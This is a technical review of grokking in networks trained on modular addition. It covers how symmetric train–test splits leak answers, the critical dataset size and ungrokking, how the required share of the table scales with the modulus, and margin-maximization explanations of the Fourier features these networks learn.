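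They tracked 20 training runs for each task, including addition modulo 113 with a 30% training fraction. Runs whose violation fell below a certain level reliably reached perfect test accuracy, while runs that stayed above it did not. They call this level a soft threshold because the boundary is slightly blurred. When they added the violation to the loss as a penalty, networks reached perfect test accuracy in fewer steps. In one experiment without weight decay, the penalty cut the time by a factor of up to 100. Tan and Huang had earlier found that a penalty for commutativity alone speeds up grokking.

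The threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that is confidently right on every pair must give nearly the same probabilities for (a, b) and (b, a). Low violation therefore follows from generalization, whatever caused it. Low violation also isn't enough to produce generalization, since a network that gave the same answer to every question would have zero violation. The MLP stuck at 19.9% is a more realistic counterexample, since it satisfied commutativity exactly from its first step but still needed 33,000 steps to generalize. If acquiring symmetry produces generalization, associativity must account for most of the effect.

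The penalty experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but they also have a confound. Suppose (2, 4) is in training and (4, 2) is held out. The loss pushes the network toward the right answer for (2, 4), and the penalty pushes its output for (4, 2) toward the same answer. The network therefore learns the answer to a held-out input, much as it would with augmentation. With 30% of ordered pairs in training, applying the penalty to every training pair would make the answers to about half of all unordered pairs available in both orders. More data usually shortens the delay before grokking, so part of the speedup may come from a larger effective training set. Measuring the speedup against a baseline with the same number of different sums would help separate the effect of more data from any other effect of the penalty.

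Hwang and Park's view still exposes a problem with calling every use of symmetry a leak. In the small table for p = 5 at the start of this report, commutativity fills six of the ten blank cells. The remaining four are 1 + 1, 4 + 4, 1 + 3 and 3 + 1. Associativity can fill 1 + 1 from three cells that are already known:

1 + 1 = 1 + (4 + 2) = (1 + 4) + 2 = 0 + 2 = 2.

In the same way, 4 + 4 = 4 + (2 + 2) = (4 + 2) + 2 = 1 + 2 = 3. The two rules together also give 1 + 3 and 3 + 1, which completes the table. If using a symmetry counted as contamination, working out the whole table from these rules would too, and no result could show that a network had learned to add.

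Commutativity lets a learner fill a blank cell by copying the stored answer from its mirror cell, so it doesn't help when both cells are blank. Associativity requires the learner to combine several stored answers, but with both rules the learner can fill every blank in this table.

For a network that adds its embeddings, a test pair whose mirror image was in training is a "leak", because the network has already trained on the same input. "Legitimate structure" is a fair description if the network's input preserves order, since answering such a pair correctly is then evidence that the network has learned that addition is commutative. But it does not show that the network can add, because a memorizer that ignores order would get the same pairs right.

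A researcher who has already trained a network can separate the two claims by reporting one score for held-out pairs whose mirror pair is in the training set and another for the rest. With p = 97 and f = 0.5, about 2,380 of the 4,705 held-out pairs have no mirror pair in training, enough for a precise score. If a network scores 95% overall and correctly answers every held-out pair whose mirror pair is in training, it is right on only about 90% of the rest.

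### Splitting unordered pairs

The more thorough remedy is to remove the duplicates before splitting, by listing each unordered pair once and dividing that list at random. The list has p(p + 1)/2 inputs. For addition modulo 97, that is 4,753 inputs instead of 9,409, and no held-out sum appears in training with its operands swapped.

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) uses a dataset of this kind with a network that adds its embeddings. Modulo 37 there are 703 unordered pairs, and he puts 70% of them in training. He simulates learning with a formula for how the first layer changes, while keeping the second layer at values that fit the training data perfectly. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. On a random split of ordered pairs with the same training fraction, a network that memorized the training pairs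 and ignored order would score about 69%, so Musat's network would probably have shown a high plateau from the start, hiding much of the rise.

Keeping only one order of each sum doesn't hurt a network that adds its embeddings, because the discarded inputs were copies of the ones kept. A network that distinguishes order loses half of its possible training examples, including the couples from which it could have learned commutativity, and Salah and Yevick's results suggest that it may then need a larger training fraction. A test set with only one order of each sum also can't be used to check whether the network gives the same answer for both orders. Keeping both orders but assigning each couple as a unit to training or to the held-out set avoids this last problem.

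The choice of split also changes what a training fraction means. At f = 0.3, an ordered split gives an order-blind network about 51% of the unordered pairs, while an unordered split gives it 30%. A researcher who switches to unordered pairs and keeps the old fraction will probably see slower grokking, or none, because the network has trained on fewer different sums. To match the earlier experiment, the unordered split would need a training fraction of about 0.51.

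## How much of the input space must a network see before it generalizes?

Researchers find out how much data a network needs by training it on different fractions of the same table. With too little data, the network fits its training pairs but doesn't generalize in the time allowed.

Power and colleagues measured how training time depends on the fraction of the table used for training. They used the composition table of S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which has 14,400 cells. For each training fraction, they took the median number of steps to reach 99% validation accuracy over seven runs. Around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised that median by 40–50%. If 1% means one percentage point, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight. Fitting the training set always took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

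A threshold measured this way depends somewhat on how long the researcher is willing to train. If the S₅ trend continued, training for ten times as many steps would lower the smallest workable fraction by only six or seven percentage points.

Nanda and colleagues varied the fraction of input pairs used to train one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the networks did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. With 30–50%, they grokked, but took longer with less data. With 60% or more, training and held-out loss fell together, without the delay that defines grokking.

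Later studies often find a threshold near 25%. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained one-layer transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107. The networks grokked with 30% of the table but not with 25% or less. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, used addition modulo 59 in which a letter could stand for either number, as in "c = 1, c + 3". They removed each held-out sum, such as 1 + 3, from the training data in every such form. After 30,000 steps, only networks trained on at least about 25% of the 3,481 number pairs could add the unseen ones.

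The 25% figure is not universal. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained a one-layer transformer on 2,000 pairs modulo 113, under 16% of the table. The model reached 100% test accuracy after about 3,500 steps.

| Study | Task | Failed with | Generalized with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | addition modulo 113 | 20% | 30% |
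| Singh and colleagues | addition and subtraction modulo 107 | 25% | 30% |
| Exoo and colleagues | addition modulo 59, with letters | less than about 25% | about 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | addition modulo 113 | 12% | 16% |

Nanda's and Zhu's groups both used a one-layer transformer with the same modulus and weight decay, so other details of the network or its training must explain the difference. Even with 30% of the data, most of Hampton and colleagues' baseline runs at this modulus did not generalize.

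### Critical dataset size and ungrokking

Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for the threshold, which *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes and extends. In this account, a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, and weight decay favors whichever needs smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while the generalizing circuit does not. The critical dataset size is the number of pairs at which both circuits need weights of the same size.

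Suppose, for illustration, that each memorized answer takes one unit of weight and a circuit for addition takes 3,000. Memorizing 2,000 training pairs takes less weight than the circuit, so training doesn't favor a switch, but at 4,000 pairs the circuit takes less. The circuit forms more slowly than memorization, so the network memorizes first and generalizes only after a delay.

This account fits another result from Nanda and colleagues. At p = 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, and the network never generalized with their usual weight decay but did when they made it five times stronger. They suggest that memorizing so few answers incurs only a small weight penalty, so weight decay must be stronger to favor the rule.

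The critical size also depends on the network. Huang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs modulo 113, with eleven runs per setting. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 pairs (23% of the table) for near-perfect validation accuracy, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000 (31%). Wider networks needed less data here, but Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained to classify film reviews.

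Near the critical size, Huang and colleagues' networks often ended up with intermediate validation accuracy. Varma and colleagues had called this semi-grokking and attributed it to the memorizing and generalizing circuits being about equally efficient. These scores should be compared with a memorization baseline, because a network that memorized 3,000 training pairs and treated (a, b) and (b, a) as the same would get about 24% of held-out pairs right.

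A network that has already generalized can return to memorizing if it continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, because memorizing again becomes more efficient than generalizing. Its held-out accuracy then drops. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. Singh and colleagues use the term the same way, for what can happen when a grokked network is fine-tuned on too little data. Huang and colleagues use it more loosely, for networks that train on too little data from the start and never generalize.

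Ungrokking shows why coverage can differ from the current training fraction. Suppose a network groks on 60% of the table and then continues training on only a sixth of those pairs, or 10% of the table. Its coverage is still 60%, but only that 10% can now help keep the generalizing circuit in place. A test of whether the network has gone back to memorizing should exclude all of the original 60%, since the network may still have some of those answers memorized.

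A network can also generalize from less data than the usual threshold if it trains on another network's outputs. Singh and colleagues first trained a "teacher" on 35% of the table for addition modulo 113. They then trained a "student" on addition modulo 107, using both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalized with 20% of its table, whereas ordinary training on 20% failed even after 30,000 iterations. The 20% figure doesn't account for what the teacher had learned from its own data. The two tasks also overlap, because both moduli give the same answer whenever a + b is less than 107, which is true of about half the student's table.

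### How the requirement changes with the modulus

Most of these experiments use moduli near 100. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically how the amount of data needed should grow with the modulus p, treating early and late training separately.

Early in training, a network's weights may change so little that the network behaves approximately like a kernel method. Mohamadi and colleagues call this phase the kernel regime. A kernel method compares a new input with each training input, using a measure of similarity fixed in advance, and predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities.

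The result for this phase applies to permutation-equivariant learners, meaning that renaming the symbols in the data changes the learner's predictions only by the same renaming. Standard training has this property when each number starts as an arbitrary token with random weights. For such a learner, the real addition table is no easier to learn than any version with its rows, columns and answers relabeled. There are a great many of these tables, and weighted sums of a limited number of fixed comparisons can't approximate them all.

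Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for some constant C, a learner in the kernel regime with fewer than Cp² training examples has an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. Such a learner therefore needs at least a fixed share of the table to generalize, however large p is.

The theorem doesn't explain the 25% threshold, since it gives no such value for C. It also concerns squared error instead of accuracy, and a network can have a large squared error while still giving the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds for accuracy.

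Later in training, a network can leave the kernel regime and learn features suited to addition. For this phase, Mohamadi and colleagues studied two-layer networks that square the value of each hidden unit. They considered networks that fit every training pair by a wide margin relative to their largest weight, where the margin is the right answer's lead over the next-best score. With n training examples, the share of the whole table that such a network gets wrong is at most on the order of

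√(p^(5/3)/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples that guarantees a low error therefore grows roughly as p^(5/3), more slowly than the p² pairs in the table. This is an upper bound on the data needed, so it doesn't imply that a network must fail with less.

In their classification experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues trained on 2p^(5/3) examples. Dividing by p² gives the share of the table, 2/p^(1/3).

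| p | Pairs in the table | 2p^(5/3) | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 529 | about 372 | 70% |
| 97 | 9,409 | about 4,100 | 44% |
| 113 | 12,769 | about 5,280 | 41% |
| 401 | 160,801 | about 43,600 | 27% |
| 9,973 | 99,460,729 | about 9.24 million | 9% |

The same rule for choosing the amount of data gives 44% of the table at p = 97 but only 9% at p = 9,973. In this theory, the required share shrinks slowly toward zero as p grows, halving each time p increases eightfold. Researchers who work only with small moduli could easily conclude that a network must always see a large part of the input space to generalize.

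Nanda and colleagues' experiments at p = 401 support the same conclusion. They trained three networks on 5% of the table, three on 10% and three on 20%. Those trained on 5% and 10% memorized their pairs and never generalized. Those trained on 20% generalized immediately, although 20% had not been enough at p = 113. The number of pairs needed still rose, since the 10% that was too little at p = 401 is about 16,080 pairs, more than the entire table at p = 113.

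If the threshold share is proportional to 1/p^(1/3), a threshold of 20–30% at p = 113 would become 13–20% at p = 401, which is consistent with these results. But two moduli, each with a wide threshold range, can't establish the exponent.

### Generalizing from 0.3% of the table

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested a much larger modulus, 9,973. The training set was 300,000 random pairs out of about 10⁸, or 0.3% of the table, and the test set was a million of the remaining pairs. LeDoux trained the same two-layer transformer on the same pairs in four different orders:

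| Order of the training pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a divided by 99, then by a; same order every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer; same order every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs, which is chance |

The two successful runs are strong evidence of generalization, because train-test overlap can add almost nothing to test accuracy at this coverage. A network that only memorized its training pairs would score 0.01% on this test set. One that also ignored the order within each pair would score about 0.31%, since only about 0.3% of the test pairs appear in training in reverse order.

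That second figure may also explain the result for the usual method, which shuffles the training data every epoch. LeDoux says this network memorized its training set without generalizing, but its score of 0.30% was well above chance. Mirror pairs would account for almost exactly this score if the network had also learned to ignore the order of the two inputs. Scoring the test pairs that have a mirror pair in the training set separately from those that don't would settle the question.

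LeDoux reran the two successful orders with six random seeds. The network generalized within 700 epochs on all six seeds with the repeated random order, and on five with the order based on remainders. LeDoux ran the other two orders with only one seed each.

According to LeDoux, the order of examples itself carries information. Each update changes the weights from which the next one starts, and repeating the same order lets the effects build up instead of canceling out. The order based on remainders gives the network a hint about arithmetic, because it places numbers 99 apart next to each other. On all six seeds, the strongest frequency in the embeddings was 101, close to 9,973 divided by 99.

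A random order contains no comparable hint, because it is chosen without regard to which numbers are neighbors. LeDoux suggests that any fixed order happens to contain some useful periodic structure. But repeating a random order gives the network no information about addition beyond what the pairs contain, so it must help by making the rule easier to find during training.

The comparison doesn't show that reshuffling prevents generalization from 0.3% of the table. The reshuffled run used a single seed and a weight decay of 0.1, a tenth of what Power's and Nanda's groups mostly used. In LeDoux's experiments modulo 97, reshuffled training took 253 epochs with a weight decay of 0.1 and 1,776 with 0.01, so stronger weight decay might have helped at p = 9,973 too. The order also mattered much less modulo 97, where training covered about 27% of the table. All three orders generalized, and the repeated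 random order took 9% to 32% fewer epochs than reshuffling, depending on weight decay.

LeDoux writes in the abstract that 300,000 pairs is well below "established sample complexity lower bounds" for the task. This overstates the conflict with theory. Mohamadi and colleagues' lower bound applies only to the kernel regime. Their p^(5/3) result, about 4.6 million pairs here, is the number that suffices under certain conditions. Generalizing from fewer pairs contradicts neither result, as LeDoux partly acknowledges later in the paper.

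### What a training fraction tells a reader

The training fraction and modulus together give the number of training pairs and let a reader calculate what a memorizer would score. The fraction alone is a poor measure of how much training data the network had. In LeDoux's 0.3% training set at p = 9,973, each number appears about 30 times in each position, slightly more often than in the 27% set at p = 97. These counts don't determine whether a network generalizes, either. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized when each number appeared about 34 times per position at p = 113, but failed to generalize with about 40 appearances at p = 401.

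The training fraction also doesn't show whether a network has learned a general rule. The delay before test accuracy rises in grokking doesn't show this either. It shows only that the network fitted its training pairs before it could handle the others. With more data, the network may learn the rule as quickly as it fits the training set, and then the gap between the training and test curves disappears. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the time to generalize fell from about 3,500 steps at the critical size to about 500 with more data, close to the time needed to fit the training pairs.

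The gap between fitting the training pairs and generalizing can also disappear without any change in the data. Mohamadi and colleagues closed it by starting training from smaller weights. The network then had to leave the kernel regime before it could fit its training pairs, so it began learning useful features earlier. Generalization took longer, even though it no longer lagged behind fitting.

Nanda and colleagues checked what their networks had learned when there was no gap. They analyzed networks trained on 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the table modulo 113, and all four used a version of the trigonometric algorithm and scored above 99.95% on held-out pairs. With 90% of the table in training, only about 1,277 pairs are held out, so a score that high means the network made no errors, even on the roughly 138 pairs that would have no mirror pair in training.

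The algorithm described some of the four networks better than others. A weighted sum of cosines at a few frequencies explained between 96% and 99% of the variation in the output scores for the networks trained on 60%, 70% and 90% of the table. It explained only 64% for the network trained on 80%, although that network's held-out accuracy was just as high.

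## Does it matter which inputs are held out?

With a random split, every number and every answer appears many times in training. At p = 97 and a training fraction of 30%, each number has about 29 training pairs in each position, and the chance that a given number never appears in the first position is about 10⁻¹⁵. The held-out pairs are scattered across the table, so the test measures whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar numbers. In a structured split, the researcher chooses the held-out pairs by a rule, which can make the test much harder or much easier.

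### Missing rows, blocks and answers

If a researcher holds out the whole row for 3, so that 3 never comes first in training, the result depends on how the network receives its inputs. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) uses a common format with a separate slot for each of the two numbers. Each slot has one entry per possible number, and a 1 marks the number present. For addition modulo 3, the input 1 + 2 becomes 010 001.

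If 3 is never the first input during training, its entry in the first slot is always 0. The weights attached to that entry have no effect on the loss, so only weight decay changes them. They contain no information about 3, so the network should do no better than chance on the missing row. A person could fill in the row by elimination, because each column lacks exactly one answer, but nothing in training rewards a network for doing this.

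Many transformers instead use the same embedding for a number in both positions. Such a network can learn about 3 from the 96 training pairs in which 3 comes second. But each of these is a held-out pair in reverse order, so the order-blind memorizer described earlier would get 96 of the 97 held-out pairs right. A high score would show that the network treats the two positions alike, but not that it can add.

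The table compares several splits for p = 97 and gives the order-blind memorizer's score on each.

| Held-out pairs | Number | Order-blind memorizer | What a higher score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of the table | about 4,705 | 50% | The network can combine familiar numbers in new pairs |
| Row 3 | 97 | 99% | Almost nothing, since the memorizer is nearly perfect |
| Row 3 and column 3 | 193 | 1% | The network can add a number it never received as an input |
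| Both numbers 49 or higher | 2,304 | 1% | The network can combine familiar numbers from a set whose members never met in training |
| Two equal numbers | 97 | 1% | The network can double numbers after training only on sums of different ones |
| Every pair with the sum 3 | 97 | 1% | The network can give an answer that was never correct in training |

When the numbers are represented as unrelated symbols, a network has little chance of passing the test that holds out both row 3 and column 3. It also has little chance when every pair that sums to 3 is held out, because training then only lowers the score for the answer 3. Failing these tests doesn't show that a network has merely memorized its training data, since it could carry out the trigonometric algorithm on every other number and have no angle for 3.

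The block of numbers from 49 to 96 is a fairer test, because each of them still has 49 training partners in each position. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so 48 consecutive numbers are no different to it from any other 48. The block's location does matter for mirror pairs. If the held-out pairs had a first number from 0 to 47 and a second from 49 to 96, the mirror of every held-out pair would be in training, and the order-blind memorizer would score 100%.

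### Splits that share a symmetry with the task

A network trained on all pairs of different numbers sees almost the whole table, so the pairs of equal numbers might look like an easy test. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, found that it can be impossible for a recursive feature machine. This is a kernel method that learns its own measure of similarity instead of keeping a fixed one. It repeats two steps:

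1. It fits every training answer exactly, using a similarity measure that depends on a matrix M. One version, the Gaussian kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs x and x′ as exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L), where L is a constant.
2. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each input entry. It averages the products of these sensitivities over the training data and takes the square root of the resulting matrix as the new M.

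M usually starts as the identity matrix, which treats all entries alike. Mallinar and colleagues had shown that these machines grok modular arithmetic without a neural network or gradient descent. In their experiments modulo 61 with random splits, the machine fitted its training data perfectly in every round. Test accuracy barely changed for the first eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%.

Tomàs and colleagues use the symmetry group of the addition table to describe the splits that cause failure. The transformations in this group preserve a pair's sum. Rotations turn (a, b) into (a + k, b − k). Reflections also swap the numbers, giving (b − k, a + k). Modulo 5, the rotation with k = 1 turns (2, 4) into (3, 3), and the reflection with k = 0 turns (2, 4) into (4, 2). All three pairs sum to 1.

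The group has 2p members, made up of p rotations, including the one that changes nothing, and p reflections. Other transformations also preserve the sum, such as turning (a, b) into (2a, b − a), but the group consists of those that rename the symbols in each position, with or without swapping the positions. Each pair is unchanged by exactly one reflection, the one with k = b − a.

A partition is invariant under a transformation if applying it to every training pair gives back the same training set. Modulo 5, holding out the diagonal leaves this training set:

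| a + b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

Swapping the two numbers maps the 20 training pairs onto themselves. The partition is therefore invariant under the subgroup made up of the swap and the identity (the transformation that changes nothing). This subgroup is non-trivial because it contains the swap. Moving (1, 2) to the test set would break the invariance, because (2, 1) would still be in training.

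For addition modulo 61, Tomàs and colleagues trained on the 3,660 pairs of different numbers and tested on the 61 pairs of equal ones. Accuracy was 0%. After they moved one random training pair to the test set, the machine with the Gaussian kernel reached 98%.

Several controls point to symmetry as the cause. Accuracy stayed near zero however many training pairs were moved to the test set together with their mirror pairs. Training on some of the diagonal pairs didn't help with the rest. The machine also failed when just one pair was held out, which always leaves a partition invariant under one reflection. Across the experiments with prime moduli, generalization failed only on partitions that were invariant under a non-trivial subgroup. A random split almost never has this kind of symmetry. For a random half of the table modulo 61 to be invariant under swapping, all 1,830 mirror couples would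 have to stay together, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁵⁵⁰.

Other kernels and operations needed more than one moved pair, and some of their intermediate scores probably don't reflect partial generalization. With the quadratic kernel, a different similarity measure, accuracy on addition was 62% after 100 moved pairs and 91% after 200. If the scores include the moved pairs, the first test set contained 100 moved pairs and 61 diagonal pairs. The machine would score 62% by getting every moved pair right and every diagonal pair wrong, and nearly all of the moved pairs still had their mirror pairs in training. To score 91% on the second test set, it must have got at least 37 of the 61 diagonal pairs right.

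After training without the diagonal, M mainly encoded the swap, so the machine had learned that (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer. This may explain the failure, because that rule doesn't help with a pair like (3, 3), which stays the same when swapped. The score of 0%, rather than the 1.6% expected from guessing, may have a simpler cause. With one blank per row and column, the right answer is the only one missing from both the blank's row and its column, so a learner that relies on which answers appear with which numbers would rank it last.

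Tomàs and colleagues also started machines from a matrix that encoded a single reflection and trained them on a random half of the table modulo 29. The machines got a held-out pair right if and only if its partner under that reflection was in the training set. When the reflection swapped the two inputs, the machines behaved exactly like the order-blind memorizer.

Such a machine can score 100% even on a structured split. In one experiment, the starting matrix encoded the swap, and the held-out pairs were those in which b = a + 10. Their mirror pairs were all in training, and the machine got every held-out pair right. When the researchers removed the mirror pairs from training, it got every held-out pair wrong. Structured splits therefore need the same check for equivalent inputs as random ones.

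### Neural networks on invariant splits

Tomàs and colleagues tested only kernels and have no proof that symmetry causes the failures. They note that other models may behave differently on the same partitions. Mallinar and colleagues give some reason to expect neural networks to behave like kernels. On random splits, their neural networks and recursive feature machines learned matrices with the same block-circulant structure, in which values repeat along diagonals. That doesn't show that the networks would fail on the same invariant splits.

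Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that a neural network can succeed on at least some of them. Their training set contains the pairs (a, b) whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p. Modulo 5, the nonzero squares are 1 and 4, so (0, 1) is in the training set and (0, 2) is not. This split always holds out the diagonal, where the difference is zero. When p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 101 does, the negative of a square is also a square, so swapping the numbers in every pair leaves the training set unchanged.

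For every prime p from 101 up, a network with one hidden layer can provably go from 0% to 100% held-out accuracy on this split while keeping every training pair correct. However, the proof starts from specially constructed weights. One group of units already performs the arithmetic, and another group produces wrong answers on held-out pairs until weight decay shrinks its weights. At p = 101, the network needs at least 515,302 hidden units. The theorem shows that generalization is possible despite the invariance, but it doesn't show that a network starting from random weights would find the rule.

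Musat's simulation, described earlier, is closer to ordinary learning. His network adds its embeddings, so his training set was in effect invariant under swapping the two inputs, yet the network generalized from 70% of the unordered pairs. The network had this symmetry built in, whereas the kernels had to learn it and apparently learned nothing else.

These results complicate the advice to keep both orders of a sum, a + b and b + a, on the same side of the split. Doing so prevents leaks between the two orders, but it also makes the split symmetric, since swapping the inputs leaves it unchanged. If a model then fails, the cause may be too little data or this symmetry. Listing each unordered pair once, in a randomly chosen order, avoids both the leaks and the symmetry.

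### Does a mismatch between training and test data cause grokking?

A split can also make the training data systematically different from the test data, which is called a distribution shift. Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues argue in *Grokking Explained* (2025) that such a shift is a key cause of grokking. In their view, small training sets lead to grokking mainly because they are unrepresentative.

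They tested this with artificial data in which each of four classes has two subclasses, each a cloud of points around its own center. All the centers are equally far apart, so the location of one subclass gives no hint about the location of the other. They reduced the share of one subclass per class in training. For example, when the reduced subclasses are 20% of the size of the others, a training set of 2,000 points has 84 points in each reduced subclass and 416 in each of the rest.

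When Carvalho and colleagues removed the subclasses from the training set completely, test accuracy plateaued at a low level. When they kept even 1% of the usual proportion of examples, the networks generalized late. Late generalization also occurred with training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 points, where they had found little grokking under balanced sampling. In a second dataset, the subclasses of a class lay close together, and the networks generalized late even to subclasses with no training examples. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to information from the neighboring subclasses.

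The missing row is a similar case. A network with separate slots can't learn the angle for 3 in the first slot if 3 never comes first in training, but a single example such as 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5 is enough in principle to determine it. A signal this weak could plausibly take a long time to affect the network's answers.

But this account doesn't explain grokking on a uniform random split of the addition table, where the training and test sets differ only by chance. At p = 113 with 30% of the pairs in training, each number comes first in about 34 training pairs, typically give or take five. That imbalance is mild compared with reducing a subclass to 20% or 1%.

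The training and held-out sets have no pairs in common at any training fraction, including 60% and above, where Nanda and colleagues saw no delay. This difference therefore can't explain why grokking occurs at some fractions and not others. Carvalho and colleagues' own results raise a similar problem, because they also saw grokking when they sampled all subclasses equally, especially with small training sets. If the chance variation in any small sample counts as a shift, the explanation adds little to the observation that small samples lead to grokking.

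Two theoretical studies help separate the shift from the delay. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier on points spread evenly over a square. It reached 100% accuracy on new points from the same square within about 100 epochs, but took about 100,000 epochs to do so on test points very close to the dividing line. The delay depended heavily on the choice of test points, which partly supports Carvalho and colleagues, although Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

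A shift between the training and test distributions can produce or lengthen the delay in grokking, but Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can also occur without one. In their model, each input has one weak feature that always determines the label and many noise features unrelated to it. The model first fits its training examples using chance patterns in the noise, which doesn't help on new examples. It learns the useful feature more slowly, over a time roughly inversely proportional to the feature's strength. Test accuracy rises only when that feature outweighs the noise.

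### Moving the sum within a text

Holding out number pairs doesn't test whether a network can handle the same sums in another format. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic via Position Curriculum*, a small transformer read sums modulo 97 as text, one character at a time. Trained on half of the pairs in a fixed format, it averaged 96.8% on held-out pairs in that format over three runs. By the standard of the previous sections, this is strong evidence of generalization.

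The study then placed filler text before the sum. Accuracy was 99.0% with the first digit at position 0 but 0.7%, about chance, with it at position 8, and it stayed near that level at every later position tested. The shifted test used random pairs, apparently from the whole table. If so, the network had trained on about half of those pairs, and it failed on them too.

Training on sums at positions from 10 to 70 largely fixed this within that range. A network trained this way, with an added penalty for giving different answers to the same sum at different positions, scored at least 97% at every tested position from 16 to 64. But it still depended on position, scoring only 5.7% and 8.0% at positions 0 and 8, which were outside its training range.

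The original network may still have had an algorithm for addition and failed because it couldn't find the digits in a new position. Accuracy on held-out pairs supports the claim that a network can add unseen pairs in the format it was trained on, but testing whether it can add wherever the sum appears requires varying the position.

### Training on inputs with many zeros

Researchers sometimes change the training distribution to make a task easier. Adding many numbers modulo q is hard for a network because the total wraps around many times. An earlier method includes more zeros in the training inputs, which reduces the wrapping, and tests on uniformly random inputs. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the input distribution differs between training and testing while the rule stays the same.

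Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, derive a lower limit on the resulting gap between test and training error. A random input of N numbers contains no zeros with probability (1 − 1/q)ᴺ. If the average error on such inputs is at least ε and the training error is at most δ, then

test error − training error ≥ ε(1 − 1/q)ᴺ − δ.

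With eight numbers modulo 113, about 93% of random inputs contain no zeros. If a network gets half of these wrong but has a training error of 1%, the gap between its error on random inputs and its training error is at least 46 percentage points. With 32 numbers modulo 17, only 14% of random inputs contain no zeros, so the same error rates guarantee a much smaller gap.

The inequality doesn't show that the zeros cause the errors, because it assumes a certain error on inputs without zeros, and the proof would work for any training distribution. With eight numbers, the method still fills all eight positions at random, exactly as in the test, in about 23% of training examples. A network with a 1% error rate on new examples from the training distribution can therefore have a test error of at most about 4.4%.

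Kikuchi and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the inputs uniform. For some training examples, the network must output the sum modulo a multiple of q, which also reduces wrapping. With eight numbers modulo 97 and a million training examples, this method reached 90.1% accuracy on uniform inputs, compared with 74.9% for the method with extra zeros. With 100,000 examples, the accuracies were 13.9% and 0.9%.

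The last figure is about what guessing would give. A network that scores this low on uniform inputs must also have been wrong on at least 22% of new examples drawn with extra zeros, so it had not learned its own training distribution well. The alternative works better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shift because the two methods also train on different answers. A researcher could measure that effect by testing each network both on new inputs drawn like its training data and on uniform ones.

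## What does learning mean when a network is trained on every input?

When a network trains on every input pair, whether by design or because random batches happened to reach them all, its accuracy on unseen inputs can't be measured. Its accuracy shows only that it fits its training data. Several groups train this way on purpose. Many settings of the weights give the right answer for every pair, and these groups want to know which one training produces and why.

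### Why training favors waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proposed an answer based on the margin. In the circle example for p = 5, the right answer to 2 + 4 scored 1 and the next-highest answers scored about 0.31, so the margin was about 0.69. A network's margin over the whole table is its smallest margin on any of the p² pairs. Doubling all the weights increases every margin without changing any answer, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size.

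Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, squares the result, and multiplies it by a list of output weights to contribute to the p scores. Suppose p is a prime above 2 and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. Among all weights of a given total size, any that achieve the largest possible margin have two properties:

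- In every active neuron, the weights for the first number, the second number and the output each form a cosine wave, and all three waves have the same frequency.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The theorem describes the best weights, not the path training takes. An earlier result connects the two by showing that as the penalty on weight size shrinks toward zero, the margin of the weights that minimize the penalized loss approaches its largest possible value. Gradient descent could still stop at other weights, but when Morwani and colleagues trained 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and nearly every neuron settled on a single frequency.

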